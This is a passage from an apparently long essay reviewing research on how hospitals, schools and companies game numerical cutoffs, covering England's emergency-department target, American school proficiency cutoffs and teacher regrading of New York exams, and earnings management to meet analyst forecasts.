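The interim targets for 2024, 2025 and 2026 all applied to March, which gave trusts a reason to concentrate their efforts in that month. The £150 million on offer in March 2025 added to that incentive, and the Royal College of Emergency Medicine found sharp but short-lived improvements that month at some of the lowest-ranked trusts.

Emergency departments usually do worse in winter, so some improvement in March would be normal without any payment. In 2022-23, before the first March target, the national result for March was 71.5%, 0.7 points above the average for the year, which gives a rough idea of the normal improvement. In 2025-26, the March result was 2.2 points above that year's average. The extra 1.5 points could reflect a push to meet the target, but performance was also recovering over this period, and a steady improvement would lift the last month of the year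 above the average. Two years are too few to separate these explanations.

The April results are more informative. Winter pressure does not return in April, so a seasonal improvement should last into the spring, while an improvement made to win the payment should fade once the deadline has passed. The drop that the College found therefore points to the payment, although some of it would probably have happened anyway, because trusts selected for one exceptionally good month tend to have a more typical month next. A better test would select the lowest-ranked trusts in February, before the improvement, and compare their March and April results with those of similar trusts in years without a payment.

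The distribution of waits could also help distinguish between these explanations. If trusts met the March target by hurrying patients who were close to four hours, the spike should grow in March and shrink in April. If departments were less busy, waits of every length should become shorter.

The 85% target for 2028-29 applies to the average for the year, so a push in one month is much less worthwhile. If a trust sees the same number of patients every month, raising its March result by six points will raise its annual result by only half a point.

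## Worked case: proficiency cutoffs in American schools

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, had two levels of cutoff, like England's emergency target. One applied to pupils and the other to schools. Each state had to test reading and maths in grades three to eight (roughly ages 8 to 14), choose a score that counted as proficient, and set the percentage of pupils in every school who had to reach that score. A school that met the percentage had made "adequate yearly progress". The required percentage had to rise to 100 by 2014.

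The proficiency target also applied separately to ethnic groups, poor pupils, pupils with disabilities and those still learning English, if a school had enough pupils in the group. If one group fell short, the whole school failed, unless it qualified for an exception for schools whose results had risen sharply. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils faced growing penalties for repeated failure. They had to let pupils transfer, then pay for tutoring, and could eventually lose their staff or management.

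The Every Student Succeeds Act replaced the law in 2015. It dropped the goal of 100% proficiency and let states design their own school ratings, but it kept the annual tests and required states to count proficiency in the ratings alongside other measures, such as pupils' progress. States must still use the results to identify schools for improvement. Education Next's *Which of the Following Approaches to State Testing Works for U.S. Schools?* raises the possibility of dropping that requirement. One of the critics' complaints it lists is that teachers concentrate on "bubble students" close to the proficiency cutoff.

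Proficiency counts therefore still matter in 2026, though less than they did. In Texas, the share of pupils meeting the standard is one part of a school's A-to-F grade, along with growth, gaps between groups and readiness for college or work, according to the local nonprofit Good Reason Houston. Poor academic performance can still lead the state to take over a school district. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the state's education commissioner ordered seven such takeovers over ten years.

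Schools' responses to a proficiency cutoff can show up in test data in two ways. If teachers give extra lessons to pupils near the cutoff, those pupils should improve more than others, producing a hump in a graph of gains against earlier achievement. The final scores may still have no spike at the cutoff, because luck on the day of the test spreads them out. A spike there usually means that somebody could set the recorded score after the test, most often by grading the paper.

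### Chicago's middle and its weakest pupils

The best-known evidence of a hump comes from Chicago, where Neal and Schanzenbach could compare pupils before and after the law. Pupils there had taken the Illinois state test since 1999, but the results had few consequences for schools until 2002.

Neal and Schanzenbach worked out how well the 1999 third-grade scores of pupils who were in fifth grade in 2001 predicted their fifth-grade scores. They then used that relationship to predict the scores of pupils who reached fifth grade in 2002, and compared the predictions with the actual scores. Little depended on any of these tests except the 2002 fifth-grade test. They made the comparison separately for ten groups of about 2,000 pupils, ranked by third-grade results.

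Pupils in the third to ninth groups, counting from the weakest, scored higher than predicted in both subjects. The gains were largest in the sixth group, at just under 0.1 standard deviations in reading and more than 0.13 in maths. The maths gain is about two points on a scale from 120 to 200. The two weakest groups did not gain. Three of their four estimates were negative, but only the weakest group's fall in maths, of about half a point, was statistically significant.

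Before the law took effect, pupils in those two groups had less than a 10% chance of reaching either mark. Pupils in the fifth group had a chance of just over 20% in maths and just under 35% in reading. The third group's gains are harder to explain, since most of these pupils were also unlikely to pass. They may have received some of the help meant for stronger classmates, or teachers may have seen promise that their scores did not show.

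Differences between ability groups might have been changing even without the law. To check this, Neal and Schanzenbach would ideally have compared two year groups from before the law, but the test was too new. They instead compared the fifth-graders of 2004 and 2005, who had all taken their tests under the law. Some ability groups did better or worse than predicted, but gains were not concentrated in the middle groups, and reading and maths showed no common pattern.

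An earlier reform in Chicago produced the same pattern. In 1996 the city began judging schools mainly by how many pupils read at or above the national norm for their grade. Fifth-graders in the middle of the range then made about an extra month of progress in reading, while those at both ends gained nothing or fell back.

Under the 1996 reform, sixth-graders had to reach a second, much lower mark to avoid summer school and possibly repeating the year. This gave more pupils a realistic goal, since even the weakest tenth had nearly a 20% chance of reaching the mark in either subject. Sixth-graders gained more than fifth-graders at every level, and those in the third and fourth tenths gained more than two months in both subjects. There was some evidence of gains in the weakest tenth, although an earlier analysis with twenty groups found almost none in the weakest twentieth. The lower mark may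 explain the larger gains, but so may the threat of summer school, which gave the pupils themselves a reason to work harder.

### How a harder standard can leave more pupils out

Neal and Schanzenbach explain the results with a model in which a school chooses how much extra teaching, e, to give each pupil. Pupil i has ability α and scores e + α plus luck. The school wants to minimise

Ψ[Σ F(t − eᵢ − αᵢ)] + c Σ eᵢ

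where t is the mark, F gives each pupil's chance of failing, Ψ is the penalty for the expected number of failures, and c is the cost of one unit of extra teaching. This resembles the earlier model with noise, except that each further point costs the same instead of more than the last. With a constant cost, the school may find it best to give some pupils no extra teaching at all.

Suppose again that a pass is worth 50 to the school, luck has a standard deviation of 10 points and the pass mark is 60. If each extra point takes effort worth 1.5, the school helps only pupils whose expected scores without help are between about 43 and 68, and it raises them all to an expected score of about 68. A pupil expected to score 44 gets nearly 24 points of help, while one expected to score 43 gets none. In practice this lower limit would be less sharp, because teachers are unsure how able each pupil is.

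If the state raises the mark to 70, the school helps pupils between about 53 and 78 instead. Those between 43 and 53 lose all their extra help to pupils who were already likely to pass at the old mark. A higher standard doesn't always have this effect. Neal and Schanzenbach assume that each additional failure hurts a school more than the last, so a standard that more pupils fail can also give the school more reason to help each of them.

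The model fits the Chicago results, but Neal and Schanzenbach had no direct measure of teachers' effort. Schools might instead have adopted textbooks or a pace of teaching that suited the middle of the class. That would still be a distortion, but schools would not have picked out particular children.

### How one Texas school chose its pupils

Direct evidence shows that some schools picked out pupils who were close to passing. Booher-Jennings (2005), in *Below the bubble*, studied an urban elementary school in Texas, a state whose accountability system also counted pupils who passed. Teachers there used earlier test results to sort pupils into groups, and concentrated on the "bubble kids" who seemed likely to pass with moderate extra teaching. Researchers call this educational triage, after the practice of sorting casualties by how much treatment can help them. Gillborn and Youdell had introduced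 the term in a study of English schools.

The teachers also directed resources to the pupils who affected the school's rating. They tried to remove other pupils from the calculation by referring them for special education. Targeting resources this way would produce a hump in learning gains. The referrals would raise the pass rate even if nobody learned anything, because they changed which pupils the state counted.

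Booher-Jennings found that teachers went along with this partly because their district and the wider school system had come to equate good teaching with high scores. Neal and Schanzenbach quote a Washington Post report of a blunter instruction at a Maryland middle school, where a staff member recalled, "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass."

Cases like these prove that triage happened, but not how common it was.

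### Why other studies found no neglect

Several large studies did not find the pattern. Matthew Springer's analysis of 300,000 pupils in a western state found that, even in failing schools, pupils above the mark gained more than one would expect if the schools had put most of their resources into pupils near it (Vanderbilt University, 2007). Ladd and Lauen (2009) followed pupils in North Carolina for ten years and found gains among those below the mark, more clearly in maths than in reading. They found little or no sign that schools ignored the weakest pupils.

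The most ambitious of these studies first appeared as Ballou and Springer's *Achievement Trade-Offs and No Child Left Behind* (2009) and covered seven states and more than two million test results. Until the 2005-06 school year, states did not have to count every grade towards a school's yearly progress, so a state might count fourth grade from the start but fifth grade only later. Ballou and Springer compared pupils' gains in the same grade before and after it began to count. For most states, they measured the gains with a separate test that schools used to diagnose pupils' needs, so teachers had little reason to coach pupils for it or alter their answers.

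Except in third grade, gains generally rose when a grade's test scores began to count, by 10% to 30% of an average year's progress. Low scorers benefited more than high scorers, and the highest scorers did worse. Some evidence suggested that schools neglected the weakest pupils in fourth and fifth grade, but from sixth grade onwards these pupils mostly did better. The published version, Ballou and Springer (2017), *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?*, concludes that gains near the proficiency cutoff generally did not come at the expense of pupils far below it, and that the evidence of losses among the highest scorers is inconsistent.

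Differences in the difficulty of the standard probably explain much of the disagreement with the Chicago study. In the elementary grades that Ballou and Springer studied, the average pupil had roughly an 80% chance of passing. Where most pupils pass easily, those near the mark are among the weakest in the school, so a teacher who concentrates on them moves help from strong pupils to weak ones. In Chicago, the mark was out of reach for the weakest pupils and difficult for those in the middle, so concentrating on pupils near it moved help away from the weakest.

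North Carolina provides a direct test because it raised its standards in maths in 2006 and in reading in 2008. The pass rate fell from 89% to 64% in maths and from 88% to 59% in reading. In *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage*, Lauen and Gaddis (2012) compared pupils in the same school after years when it missed its target and after years when it met it, and examined how the effect of missing the target changed when the standard rose. The effects are in standard deviations.

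| Pupils' position the year before | Change in effect, maths | Change in effect, reading |
|---|---|---|
| Well below the mark | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Near the mark | +0.22 | +0.07 |
| Well above the mark | +0.11 | 0.00 |

The harder standard raised maths scores most for pupils near the mark, much as the model predicts. In reading, only the difference between these pupils and those well above the mark was statistically significant. The weakest pupils gained less than those near the mark but did not lose ground in either subject, which is a milder form of triage than abandoning them.

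Ballou and Springer warn that schools that miss a target after an unusually bad year tend to recover the next year whatever they do. This recovery may have inflated Lauen and Gaddis's estimates, but it should lift pupils of all abilities, so it doesn't explain the hump well. Ladd and Lauen's finding also looks less like a contradiction, since North Carolina's standards were low until the mid-2000s.

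The studies also disagree about which pupils a school has reason to help. In Neal and Schanzenbach's model, these are the pupils whom extra teaching could raise to a passing score. Ballou and Springer define the marginal pupil by how many passes the school needs. If 60 of a school's 100 pupils must pass, the marginal pupil is the one with the 60th-highest autumn score. If that pupil has a 90% chance of passing, the school is likely to meet its target. If the chance is 20%, the school is likely to miss it, and Ballou and Springer expect the school to concentrate on pupils near 60th place.

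In the second school, however, the pupils with an even chance of passing might be around 40th place, and teachers who chose the children closest to the passing mark would concentrate on them. Ballou and Springer test for larger gains around the 60th pupil, so they could miss this kind of triage or even count it as evidence against triage. Their definition follows the law's wording more closely, but *Below the bubble* suggests that teachers thought about who could pass, and probably few of them calculated which pupil would bring the school up to its percentage.

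Ballou and Springer's most surprising result is that schools unlikely to miss their targets responded the most, while those in greatest danger responded little or even in the wrong direction. Using each school's weakest ethnic group to define the marginal pupil reduced this pattern but did not remove it. They suggest that a small risk of failure may matter more to a school with a good reputation, and that struggling schools may lack the means to improve. The worst-placed schools may also have had little to gain. Like the hospital at 82% in the earlier example, a school that expects to miss its target by a wide margin gets no reward for coming a little closer, unless it can improve enough to qualify for the exception. If so, a measure of pressure that keeps rising as a school's position worsens would be wrong for the schools where one expects the most triage.

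Ballou and Springer's comparison would largely miss the effect of a school changing its teaching in every grade in response to the law in 2002, because the grades that counted would differ little from the others. Neal and Schanzenbach's comparison would capture that change, but it would also include the effects of anything else that happened in Chicago's schools between 2001 and 2002.

### More learning or practice for one test

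Neal and Schanzenbach measured gains on the test that carried the penalties and did not try to establish whether those gains would also appear on other tests. Extra lessons might teach a pupil fractions, or only how to answer the kind of fraction questions used on that test.

In *Measure for Measure*, Jennings and Sohn (2014) compared the two possibilities in a large urban district where pupils took two sets of tests of similar skills. One set determined whether schools met the federal target, and the other had no consequences for schools or teachers. The Society Pages' *Testing in the Trenches* (2014), a summary of their work, identifies the district as Houston and the years as 2001 to 2004.

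On the high-stakes test, fewer pupils passed maths than reading. In maths, the stronger pupils improved while the weaker ones fell back, and in reading the reverse happened. One would expect this if teachers concentrated on pupils near the passing mark, since the harder maths standard put that mark further up the class. The pattern also strengthens the case that the difficulty of the standard explains why other studies disagree.

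Neither pattern appeared on the low-stakes test. Jennings and Sohn conclude that teachers gave pupils near the mark more practice in skills specific to the high-stakes test, and they found some evidence that this was most common in the lowest-performing schools. If the extra attention had taught these pupils more maths in general, part of their advantage should have shown up on the low-stakes test. Much of the hump in Houston was therefore probably gaming, and the same may be true in Chicago.

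Other possible explanations are that the second test matched the state curriculum less well or that pupils did not try as hard on it. But low effort would hide a real hump only if it were especially common among pupils near the cutoff, and there is no obvious reason for that.

Jennings and Sohn's result concerns the gaps between pupils, which would not change if all pupils improved by the same amount, so pupils may still have learned more. Ballou and Springer found larger overall gains on a test that mostly carried no penalties, which suggests that the law led to some real learning. They found no hump on that test, as one would expect from Jennings and Sohn's results. Together, the studies suggest that accountability improved teaching somewhat for many pupils, and that much of the additional gain near the mark came from preparing for a particular test.

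### New York's pass marks

The clearest spike appears in scores on the New York exit exams discussed earlier, the Regents Examinations, which are scored from 0 to 100. To graduate, pupils had to pass exams in five core subjects. Originally, a 55 in each was enough for the lowest diploma, and the more prestigious Regents diploma required 65. Until 2012, teachers at the pupil's own school graded the exams.

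*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.6 million exams that more than 500,000 New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. According to Andrews (2016), pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

To estimate how many scores teachers had raised, Dee and colleagues fitted a sixth-order polynomial to the scores away from the pass marks. The grading rules suggested which scores to leave out around each mark. Teachers had to regrade maths and science papers that scored 60 to 64, and school principals could order the same for papers that scored 50 to 54. The number of scores missing from these ranges closely matched the excess at or just above the marks. Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers raised about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short, or about 6% of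 all the exams.

Honest regrading, which might catch a correct answer that a tired teacher overlooked, would lower some scores and raise others well past the cutoff. But in maths and science, where teachers could add single points, nearly all the excess was at exactly 55 and 65.

On the English exam, one extra essay point usually added four points to the final score, so a paper scoring 61 to 64 could reach the passing score of 65, but a paper scoring 60 would only reach 64. If teachers had been correcting mistakes, they would have raised some papers from 60 to 64, and the shortage of papers at 64 would have been smaller than at 61 to 63. If anything, it was larger, which suggests that teachers looked for papers that needed only one more essay point to pass.

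In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop regrading papers just below the pass marks, and the manipulation fell by about 80%. The rest disappeared with the 2012 reform, which had teachers from other schools grade the papers in a few central locations.

New York's state tests for grades three to eight also had important cutoffs, but the state graded them centrally, and the scores show no break at the cutoffs. No Child Left Behind encouraged schools to focus on students near the cutoff in these grades, but this triage would not have shown up as a spike in the scores.

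### Why teachers raised the scores

Schools had their own reasons to want more passes, since both federal and city ratings depended on the exams. Yet Dee and colleagues found little sign that these pressures drove the manipulation. The table gives the estimated share of near-miss scores that teachers raised.

| Source of pressure | Schools under more pressure | Schools under less pressure |
|---|---|---|
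| Federal and city ratings | 42.4% (2008-10, with both) | 60.0% (2001-02, before either) |
| Federal target in the previous year | 44.1% (missed it) | 43.8% (met it) |
| City grade in the previous year | 43.4% (D or F) | 42.1% (A or B) |
| Bonuses for staff | 41.3% (offered them) | 44.2% (not offered them) |

The last row comes from a randomised experiment, so differences between the schools should not explain the result. However, the incentive for any one grader was weak, because the bonus of up to $3,000 per staff member depended on the whole school's performance, and exam passes were only part of that.

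Dee and colleagues suggest that teachers often acted out of altruism, to spare pupils the consequences of failing. The share of near-miss scores that teachers raised varied from 24% at schools near the low end of the range to 56% at those near the high end. It also varied between departments within a school. The rates for the two history exams, which the same teachers probably graded, were closely related, but those for most other pairs of subjects were not. A department's rate tended to persist when its teachers stayed and to change when they left. Within schools, teachers were less likely to raise the scores of pupils with poor behaviour or many absences.

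The spike is therefore good evidence of gaming, but weak evidence that schools were gaming their own ratings. The main reward seems to have been the pupil's diploma. An official who saw the spike in 2010 and blamed the school ratings might have abolished them without stopping the manipulation, which was more common before the ratings existed.

### What passing did for the pupils

Because the reforms ended the manipulation abruptly, Dee and colleagues could also estimate its effect on pupils. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares how results changed over time for pupils a reform affected and pupils it did not.

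Having a teacher raise their score over the pass mark increased a pupil's chance of graduating from high school by 16.7 percentage points, but reduced their chance of completing the requirements for the advanced diploma by 9.8 points.

Graduation depended on the recorded score, so the rise in graduation is not a sign of learning. The fall in advanced work is more informative. A pupil who fails introductory algebra may have to retake it and may understand it better the second time, whereas one who passes because a teacher raised the score moves on without that foundation. Dee and colleagues conclude that raising scores helped pupils who were close to dropping out but hurt stronger pupils who would have benefited from another attempt.

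Other research has found that inflating scores can help or harm pupils. Dee and colleagues cite a Swedish study by Diamond and Persson, which found that pupils whose teachers had inflated their test scores completed between six months and a year more education. They also cite work by Apperson, Bueno and Sass, who found that pupils from American middle schools where cheating had occurred were more likely to drop out of high school. A raised score may do more good when it helps a child gain a qualification than when it mainly hides the child's need for help.

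The New York estimates describe only the pupils whose scores teachers changed. They leave out any effect on other pupils, such as their diplomas losing value if employers learned that some passing scores were inflated.

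## Worked case: earnings that just meet forecasts

American listed companies report results every quarter. Earnings per share, a company's profit divided by the number of its shares, draws the most attention. A company with 100 million shares and a profit of $50 million earns 50 cents a share. Analysts at brokerage firms publish forecasts of this figure, and data services average them into a consensus. If the consensus was 51 cents, the company has missed it by a cent, or about $1 million. The real shortfall can be smaller, because companies round to the nearest cent. A profit of $50.4 million would still be reported as 50 cents a share, but another $100,000 would raise the reported figure to 51 cents and meet the forecast.

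Investors may react badly to such a miss because they assume most companies can find one more cent when they need it, so a company that fails to may have hidden problems. Executives who own shares then lose money, and some lose a bonus or a job. A cutoff can matter even if only a few people care about it, as Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser (1999) point out in *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds*. Suppose a quarter of company boards would each have a 40% chance of firing the chief executive over a small loss, and the rest would do nothing. A chief executive who does not know which kind of board they have faces a 10% risk of dismissal, which may be reason enough to avoid the loss.

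Companies face three cutoffs that are easy to confuse: zero profit, the profit from the same period a year earlier, and the analysts' forecast. A company that earned 55 cents a share last year and now reports 51 cents against a forecast of 50 has made a profit and beaten the forecast, but has fallen short of last year. Zero never changes and last year's profit is already on record, but analysts can revise their forecast until shortly before the company reports.

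### The founding studies

*Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997) studied American companies from 1976 to 1994 and found unusually few small losses and small declines in earnings, and unusually many small profits and small increases.

Degeorge and colleagues added the analysts' forecast to the thresholds tested. They collected more than 100,000 quarterly reports by 5,387 companies from 1974 to 1996, left out the tenth of companies with the highest share prices and the tenth with the lowest, and counted the remaining reports in one-cent bins. They then used a density test, in which a statistic above 2 is strong evidence of a jump. The statistic was 6.6 at last year's earnings, 5.6 at the forecast and 4.4 at a profit of one cent. Like any density test, this one does not measure how many reports moved.

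To rank the three cutoffs, Degeorge and colleagues checked whether the jump at each one persisted among companies that had met or missed one of the others. The jump at a one-cent profit always persisted. The jump at last year's earnings disappeared among companies with losses, and the jump at the forecast appeared only among companies that had met both other cutoffs. Executives apparently gained little from reporting a large loss that was slightly smaller than forecast.

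Their model explains how executives could produce these jumps by moving profit between years. An executive earns a bonus of 10 for reaching the cutoff and can borrow an amount M from next year to raise this year's earnings, which reduces next year's earnings by e^M − 1. Borrowing one unit reduces them by 1.7, two units by 6.4 and three by 19.1. If we ignore the effect on next year's bonus, borrowing up to about 2.6 units to reach the cutoff is worthwhile. An executive who is further below the cutoff does better to give up on the bonus and push profit into next year, which also lowers next year's cutoff. This is called taking a "big bath".

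The ratchet effect also gives executives who are slightly past the cutoff a reason to hold some profit back. Part of the surplus of firms just past the cutoff can therefore come from executives who lowered good results.

If companies match last year's earnings by borrowing from future earnings, they should do worse afterwards. Degeorge and colleagues compared annual results among companies whose final quarter had been at least as good as a year earlier. Companies that had missed the previous year's earnings by one to five cents a share then raised their earnings by a median of 13 cents. The median rise was 8 cents for companies that had matched the previous year's earnings or beaten them by up to four cents.

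This fits the idea of borrowing, but companies that had beaten the previous year by five to nine cents managed only 9 cents, which was not a statistically significant difference from 8. The companies that missed stand out. Some of them may have deliberately understated their earnings slightly to make later results look better, which would also be a distortion but would not explain the surplus of companies on the passing side of the threshold.

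### Four ways to meet a forecast

Suppose a company is on course to earn 49 cents a share and analysts expect 50. The company can still meet the forecast exactly in four ways.

| Method | Example | Reported earnings | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting choices | Managers assume that fewer customers will fail to pay | 50 | 50 |
| Cuts to real spending | Managers postpone maintenance or training | 50 | 50 |
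| Guiding analysts downward | Managers hint that the quarter has been weak | 49 | 49 |
| Analysts' own caution | Analysts shade their published forecasts down to please managers | 49 | 49 |

All four methods put the company in the same bar of the graph. Managers change the result in the first two, and the cutoff moves in the other two.

Companies have some choice over the profit they report because profit is not the same as cash. A company records a sale when the sale happens, even if the customer pays months later, and has to estimate how many customers will never pay. Accountants call these adjustments between cash and profit accruals. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be given its circumstances. They treat the remainder, known as discretionary accruals, as a sign of manipulation, but it also includes any error in their estimate.

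Cutting real spending is harder to detect, because a company may have good reasons to spend less. In *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, Roychowdhury found abnormal activity of this kind at companies reporting small annual profits. Tests suggested that these companies were trying to avoid losses rather than responding sensibly to business conditions. Roychowdhury also found some evidence that companies used these methods to meet annual forecasts.

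Managers can lower analysts' forecasts through public statements or in conversations with the analysts. Degeorge and colleagues retell a story from *Fortune* in which Bill Gates and Microsoft's finance chief described the company's future to analysts in particularly bleak terms, then congratulated each other when they realised they had lowered expectations. This is gaming by the definition used here, because the company does better against the forecast without earning more, but an audit of its accounts would not find it.

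Analysts may also publish low forecasts without prompting. They depend on executives for information, and executives like to beat forecasts by a little. Bissessur and Veenman (2016), in *Analyst Information Precision and Small Earnings Surprises*, argue that analysts can do this favour only when they know roughly what a company will earn. Suppose an analyst privately expects 20 cents and publishes 18. If earnings could fall anywhere between 18 and 22 cents, the company is certain to meet the forecast. If they could fall anywhere between 0 and 40 cents, with every value equally likely, publishing 18 instead of 20 raises the company's chance only from 50% to 55%. To help as much in the second case, the analyst would have to publish a forecast that could turn out embarrassingly wrong.

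Bissessur and Veenman tested this on 118,730 quarterly reports from 1993 to 2013, using disagreement among analysts to measure uncertainty. Disagreement was about 50% greater before reports that missed the forecast by one or two cents than before reports that beat it by the same amount. Accuracy alone does not explain this, because accurate forecasts should make small misses as common as small beats. Analysts' caution is a plausible explanation, and they still found the relationship after allowing for earnings management and guidance.

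The result undermines the common research method of suspecting a company of managing its earnings if it exactly meets its forecast or beats it by a cent. Bissessur and Veenman tested several measures of how hard it is for a company to manage its earnings. On each measure, companies that would find it harder seemed less likely to be suspects, but most of these relationships disappeared once they controlled for disagreement among analysts. Many of the suspects may simply have been easy to forecast.

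### The dispute over scaling and selection

Burgstahler and Dichev divided each company's earnings by its market value to put large and small companies in one graph. Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, argued that this kind of scaling could itself produce the pattern. Suppose 100 companies each earn one cent a share and 100 others each lose one cent, so that small profits and small losses are equally common. Investors tend to pay less for shares in companies that lose money. If shares cost $10 in the profitable companies and $1.25 in the others, the profits are 0.1% of the share price and the losses are 0.8%. In a graph with bins half a percentage point wide, all 100 profits fall in the first bin above zero and no losses fall in the first bin below it.

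Degeorge and colleagues had already noticed a related problem with scaling. Companies round earnings per share to the cent, and dividing the rounded figures spreads out one-cent profits and losses but leaves zeros at zero. Scaling can therefore pile up cases at exactly zero, so they did not scale their own figures. They thought the deepest part of the dip in Burgstahler and Dichev's graph of earnings changes was probably spurious for the same reason.

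The other objection is that the sample leaves out more cases from below zero than from above. Scaling by market value requires a share price from the start of the year, and companies without one are more likely to make losses. Durtschi and Easton also argued that analysts' errors shape the graph around the forecast. Analysts tend to make much larger errors when they are too optimistic than when they are too pessimistic, so earnings that miss the forecast are widely spread, while those that beat it stay close to it. A second paper, *Earnings Management?* (Durtschi and Easton, 2009), presented further evidence that such factors probably caused the jumps.

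Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) replied in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, using about 150,000 annual reports from 1990 to 2009. Durtschi and Easton had found no jump at zero in unscaled profits, which they counted in bins of $100,000. Burgstahler and Chuk point out that this bin size suits some companies much better than others. In the smallest quarter of companies, the median market value was $7.5 million, and few managers could easily shift profits by $100,000. In the largest quarter, it was almost $2 billion, and managers could shift profits by far more. Most of the companies in the graph were also small, because large companies' profits are rarely so close to zero.

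Burgstahler and Chuk therefore graphed each size quartile separately, still without scaling, using bins that ranged from $20,000 for the smallest companies to $2.5 million for the largest. Clear jumps appeared in the upper three quartiles. The result for the smallest companies was inconclusive because their distribution peaks just above zero, where one would expect many cases anyway.

They also tested the share-price argument directly. Their scaled graph had 762 more reports in the first bin above zero than in the first bin below it.

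| Share price at the start of the year | Difference between the two bins | Part of the total | Lower prices at companies with one-cent losses than with one-cent profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $2.50 | 80 | 10% | Yes |
| $2.50 to $9.31 | 286 | 38% | No significant difference |
| $9.31 to $22.00 | 241 | 32% | No significant difference |
| Above $22.00 | 155 | 20% | No significant difference |

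The price difference that Durtschi and Easton relied on exists only among the lowest-priced shares, so it leaves at least 90% of the jump unexplained. This is a convincing answer on scaling. Burgstahler and Chuk based their bin widths on earlier studies and on the size of error that auditors usually tolerate, rather than choosing widths that produced the jumps.

Manipulating 381 reports would be enough to produce the difference of 762 if every manipulated report moved from the bin just below zero to the bin just above, because each such move widens the difference by two. Those 381 reports are about a quarter of 1% of the sample. The true number could be lower, because the bin above zero would probably have held more reports anyway, or higher, because some companies may have started further below zero.

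Burgstahler and Chuk address selection with a hypothetical example in which companies with share prices report 175 small profits and 75 small losses, while companies without prices report 125 of each. Adding the second group lowers the ratio of profits to losses from 2.3 to 1.5, but does not explain why the ratio was 2.3 in the first group. The argument is sound for this example, but selection could still create a jump if the chance of being in the sample changed abruptly at zero, as it might if a stock exchange required companies to make a profit before listing. The effect would probably be weak, because the price comes from the start of the year, before anyone knows whether that year will end in a profit.

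Burgstahler and Chuk also found jumps at multiples of ten cents a share, with a particularly clear one at a dollar. Neither scaling nor a shortage of loss-making companies can explain these jumps. *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling* avoids the selection problem by comparing matched pairs, and it also examines irregularities in the last digit of reported earnings. Such patterns are good evidence that companies adjust their figures, but some of the effort to reach zero may therefore come from a preference for round numbers.

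The jump at zero profit survives the objection about scaling and probably the one about selection. The jump at last year's earnings is also fairly secure, since Degeorge and colleagues found it without scaling. They also found the jump at the forecast without scaling, but Burgstahler and Chuk's paper is about zero profit and does not address the points about analysts. More companies meet forecasts than just miss them, but the graph alone cannot show how many got there by changing their earnings.

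### Evidence beyond the graph

Corrected accounts provide a more direct test. A 2013 study by Donelson and colleagues, which Burgstahler and Chuk cite, examined companies that shareholders had sued and that later restated their earnings. The distribution of the original figures jumped at the cutoffs, including the forecast, but the distribution of the restated figures did not. Scaling and selection cannot explain this difference, because both sets of figures come from the same companies. However, any large correction would scatter companies that had gathered at a cutoff, whatever the reason they were there. Companies that were sued and restated their earnings are also a poor guide to how common manipulation is elsewhere.

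Executives' share sales provide evidence of motive. In *Trading incentives to meet the analyst forecast*, McVay, Nagar and Tang (2006) studied 21,952 quarterly reports from the 1990s that had met the forecast exactly, beaten it by a cent, or missed it by one or two cents. After the report, managers of companies that had just met the forecast sold about 56% more stock, relative to their holdings, than managers of companies that had just missed it.

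Companies whose managers later sold more shares were also more likely to have used discretionary accruals to reach the forecast, which suggests that the managers were not simply selling after good news. McVay and colleagues found no such link for directors and large shareholders, who also sell after good news but have less control over the accounts. The link between meeting the forecast and selling shares was weaker at companies where outsiders held most board seats. Together these results are good evidence that some managers raised earnings to sell at a better price. McVay and colleagues also found signs of downward guidance at companies that had just met the forecast, but no more of it where managers sold shares.

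Other studies of accruals give less clear results. Bissessur and Veenman cite work by Badertscher and colleagues on companies that probably managed their earnings and later had to restate them. Discretionary accruals were not unusually high among those that had met the forecast exactly or beaten it by a cent. About 55% of the manipulated results lay outside those two bins, so researchers who looked for manipulation only in the spike would have missed them and wrongly suspected many honest companies.

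Degiannakis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative Approach to Detect Earnings Management to Meet or Beat Benchmarks*, subtracted discretionary accruals from reported earnings and found that the jumps at zero disappeared. They conclude that managers had used accruals to create the jumps. The test is weaker than it looks, because subtracting any poorly measured quantity smooths out jumps. A fairer test would subtract random amounts of the same size and check whether the jumps remained.

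Bunching just above zero can mislead researchers about which companies manage their earnings most. Suppose that old companies report more small profits than small losses, while young companies report equal numbers. Old companies might manage their earnings more, or they might just be more profitable, so that their distribution rises more steeply through zero. *Modeling the Determinants of Meet-or-Just-Beat Behavior in Distribution Discontinuity Tests* (Byzalov and Basu, 2019) develops tests that account for several company characteristics at once and look for departures from the smooth distribution those characteristics would predict. The paper reports that its method does considerably better than the standard regressions and changes the interpretation of a major finding in the field.

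Executives readily admit that forecasts influence them. In a 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, managers said they would bear real costs to reach earnings targets. Several finance chiefs preferred to meet a target or beat it slightly rather than surprise the market with a very good result every quarter. This supports the idea that companies hold back good results as well as inflate poor ones. In another survey, cited by Burgstahler and Chuk, 99.4% of finance chiefs thought that at least some companies managed their earnings. These answers are good evidence that the practice exists, but respondents may be more willing to accuse other companies than to describe what their own does.

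Most attempts to measure the influence of forecasts, including a 2019 study by Bird, Karolyi and Ruchti, rely on bunching. Shore (2023), in *Living up to Analyst Expectations*, used mergers between brokerage firms instead. When two brokers with analysts covering the same company merge, one of the analysts often loses their job. If the one who leaves tends to be optimistic, the consensus forecast falls for reasons unrelated to the company's business. Shore identified 27 such mergers between 1990 and 2020.

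A forecast shock of one standard deviation changed earnings by 1.04 standard deviations in the same direction, and the change came entirely from accruals. Companies responded to both lower and higher forecasts. A simple step in the reward doesn't easily explain this, because it gives a company no reason to report less when the forecast falls. Companies may be holding profit back for next year. Or, as Shore suggests, executives may treat the forecast as a guide to what investors will believe and adjust their earnings along the whole range. If so, bunching captures only a small part of the response.

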